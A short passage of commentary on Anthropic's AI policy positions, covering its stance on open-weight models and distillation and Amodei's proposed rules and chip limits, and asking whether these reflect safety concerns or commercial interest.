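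Anthropic's commercial interest is clearer on open-weight models and distillation. In July it did not sign an open letter defending open-weight models, and it published its own position three days later, according to the software developer Willison. It said it had never asked for a ban on such models, but it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, which compete with Claude at far lower prices. Open-weight models also pose a real danger, since nobody can take back published weights.

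Amodei is specific about the rules he wants for American companies, such as a wait of 60 to 90 days, and about the chips he wants kept from China. The first would burden Anthropic, and the second its Chinese competitors. He is much vaguer about limits that would bind Anthropic and DeepSeek equally. He would probably write this way whether he sincerely feared Chinese AI as much as uncontrolled AI or was protecting his business.
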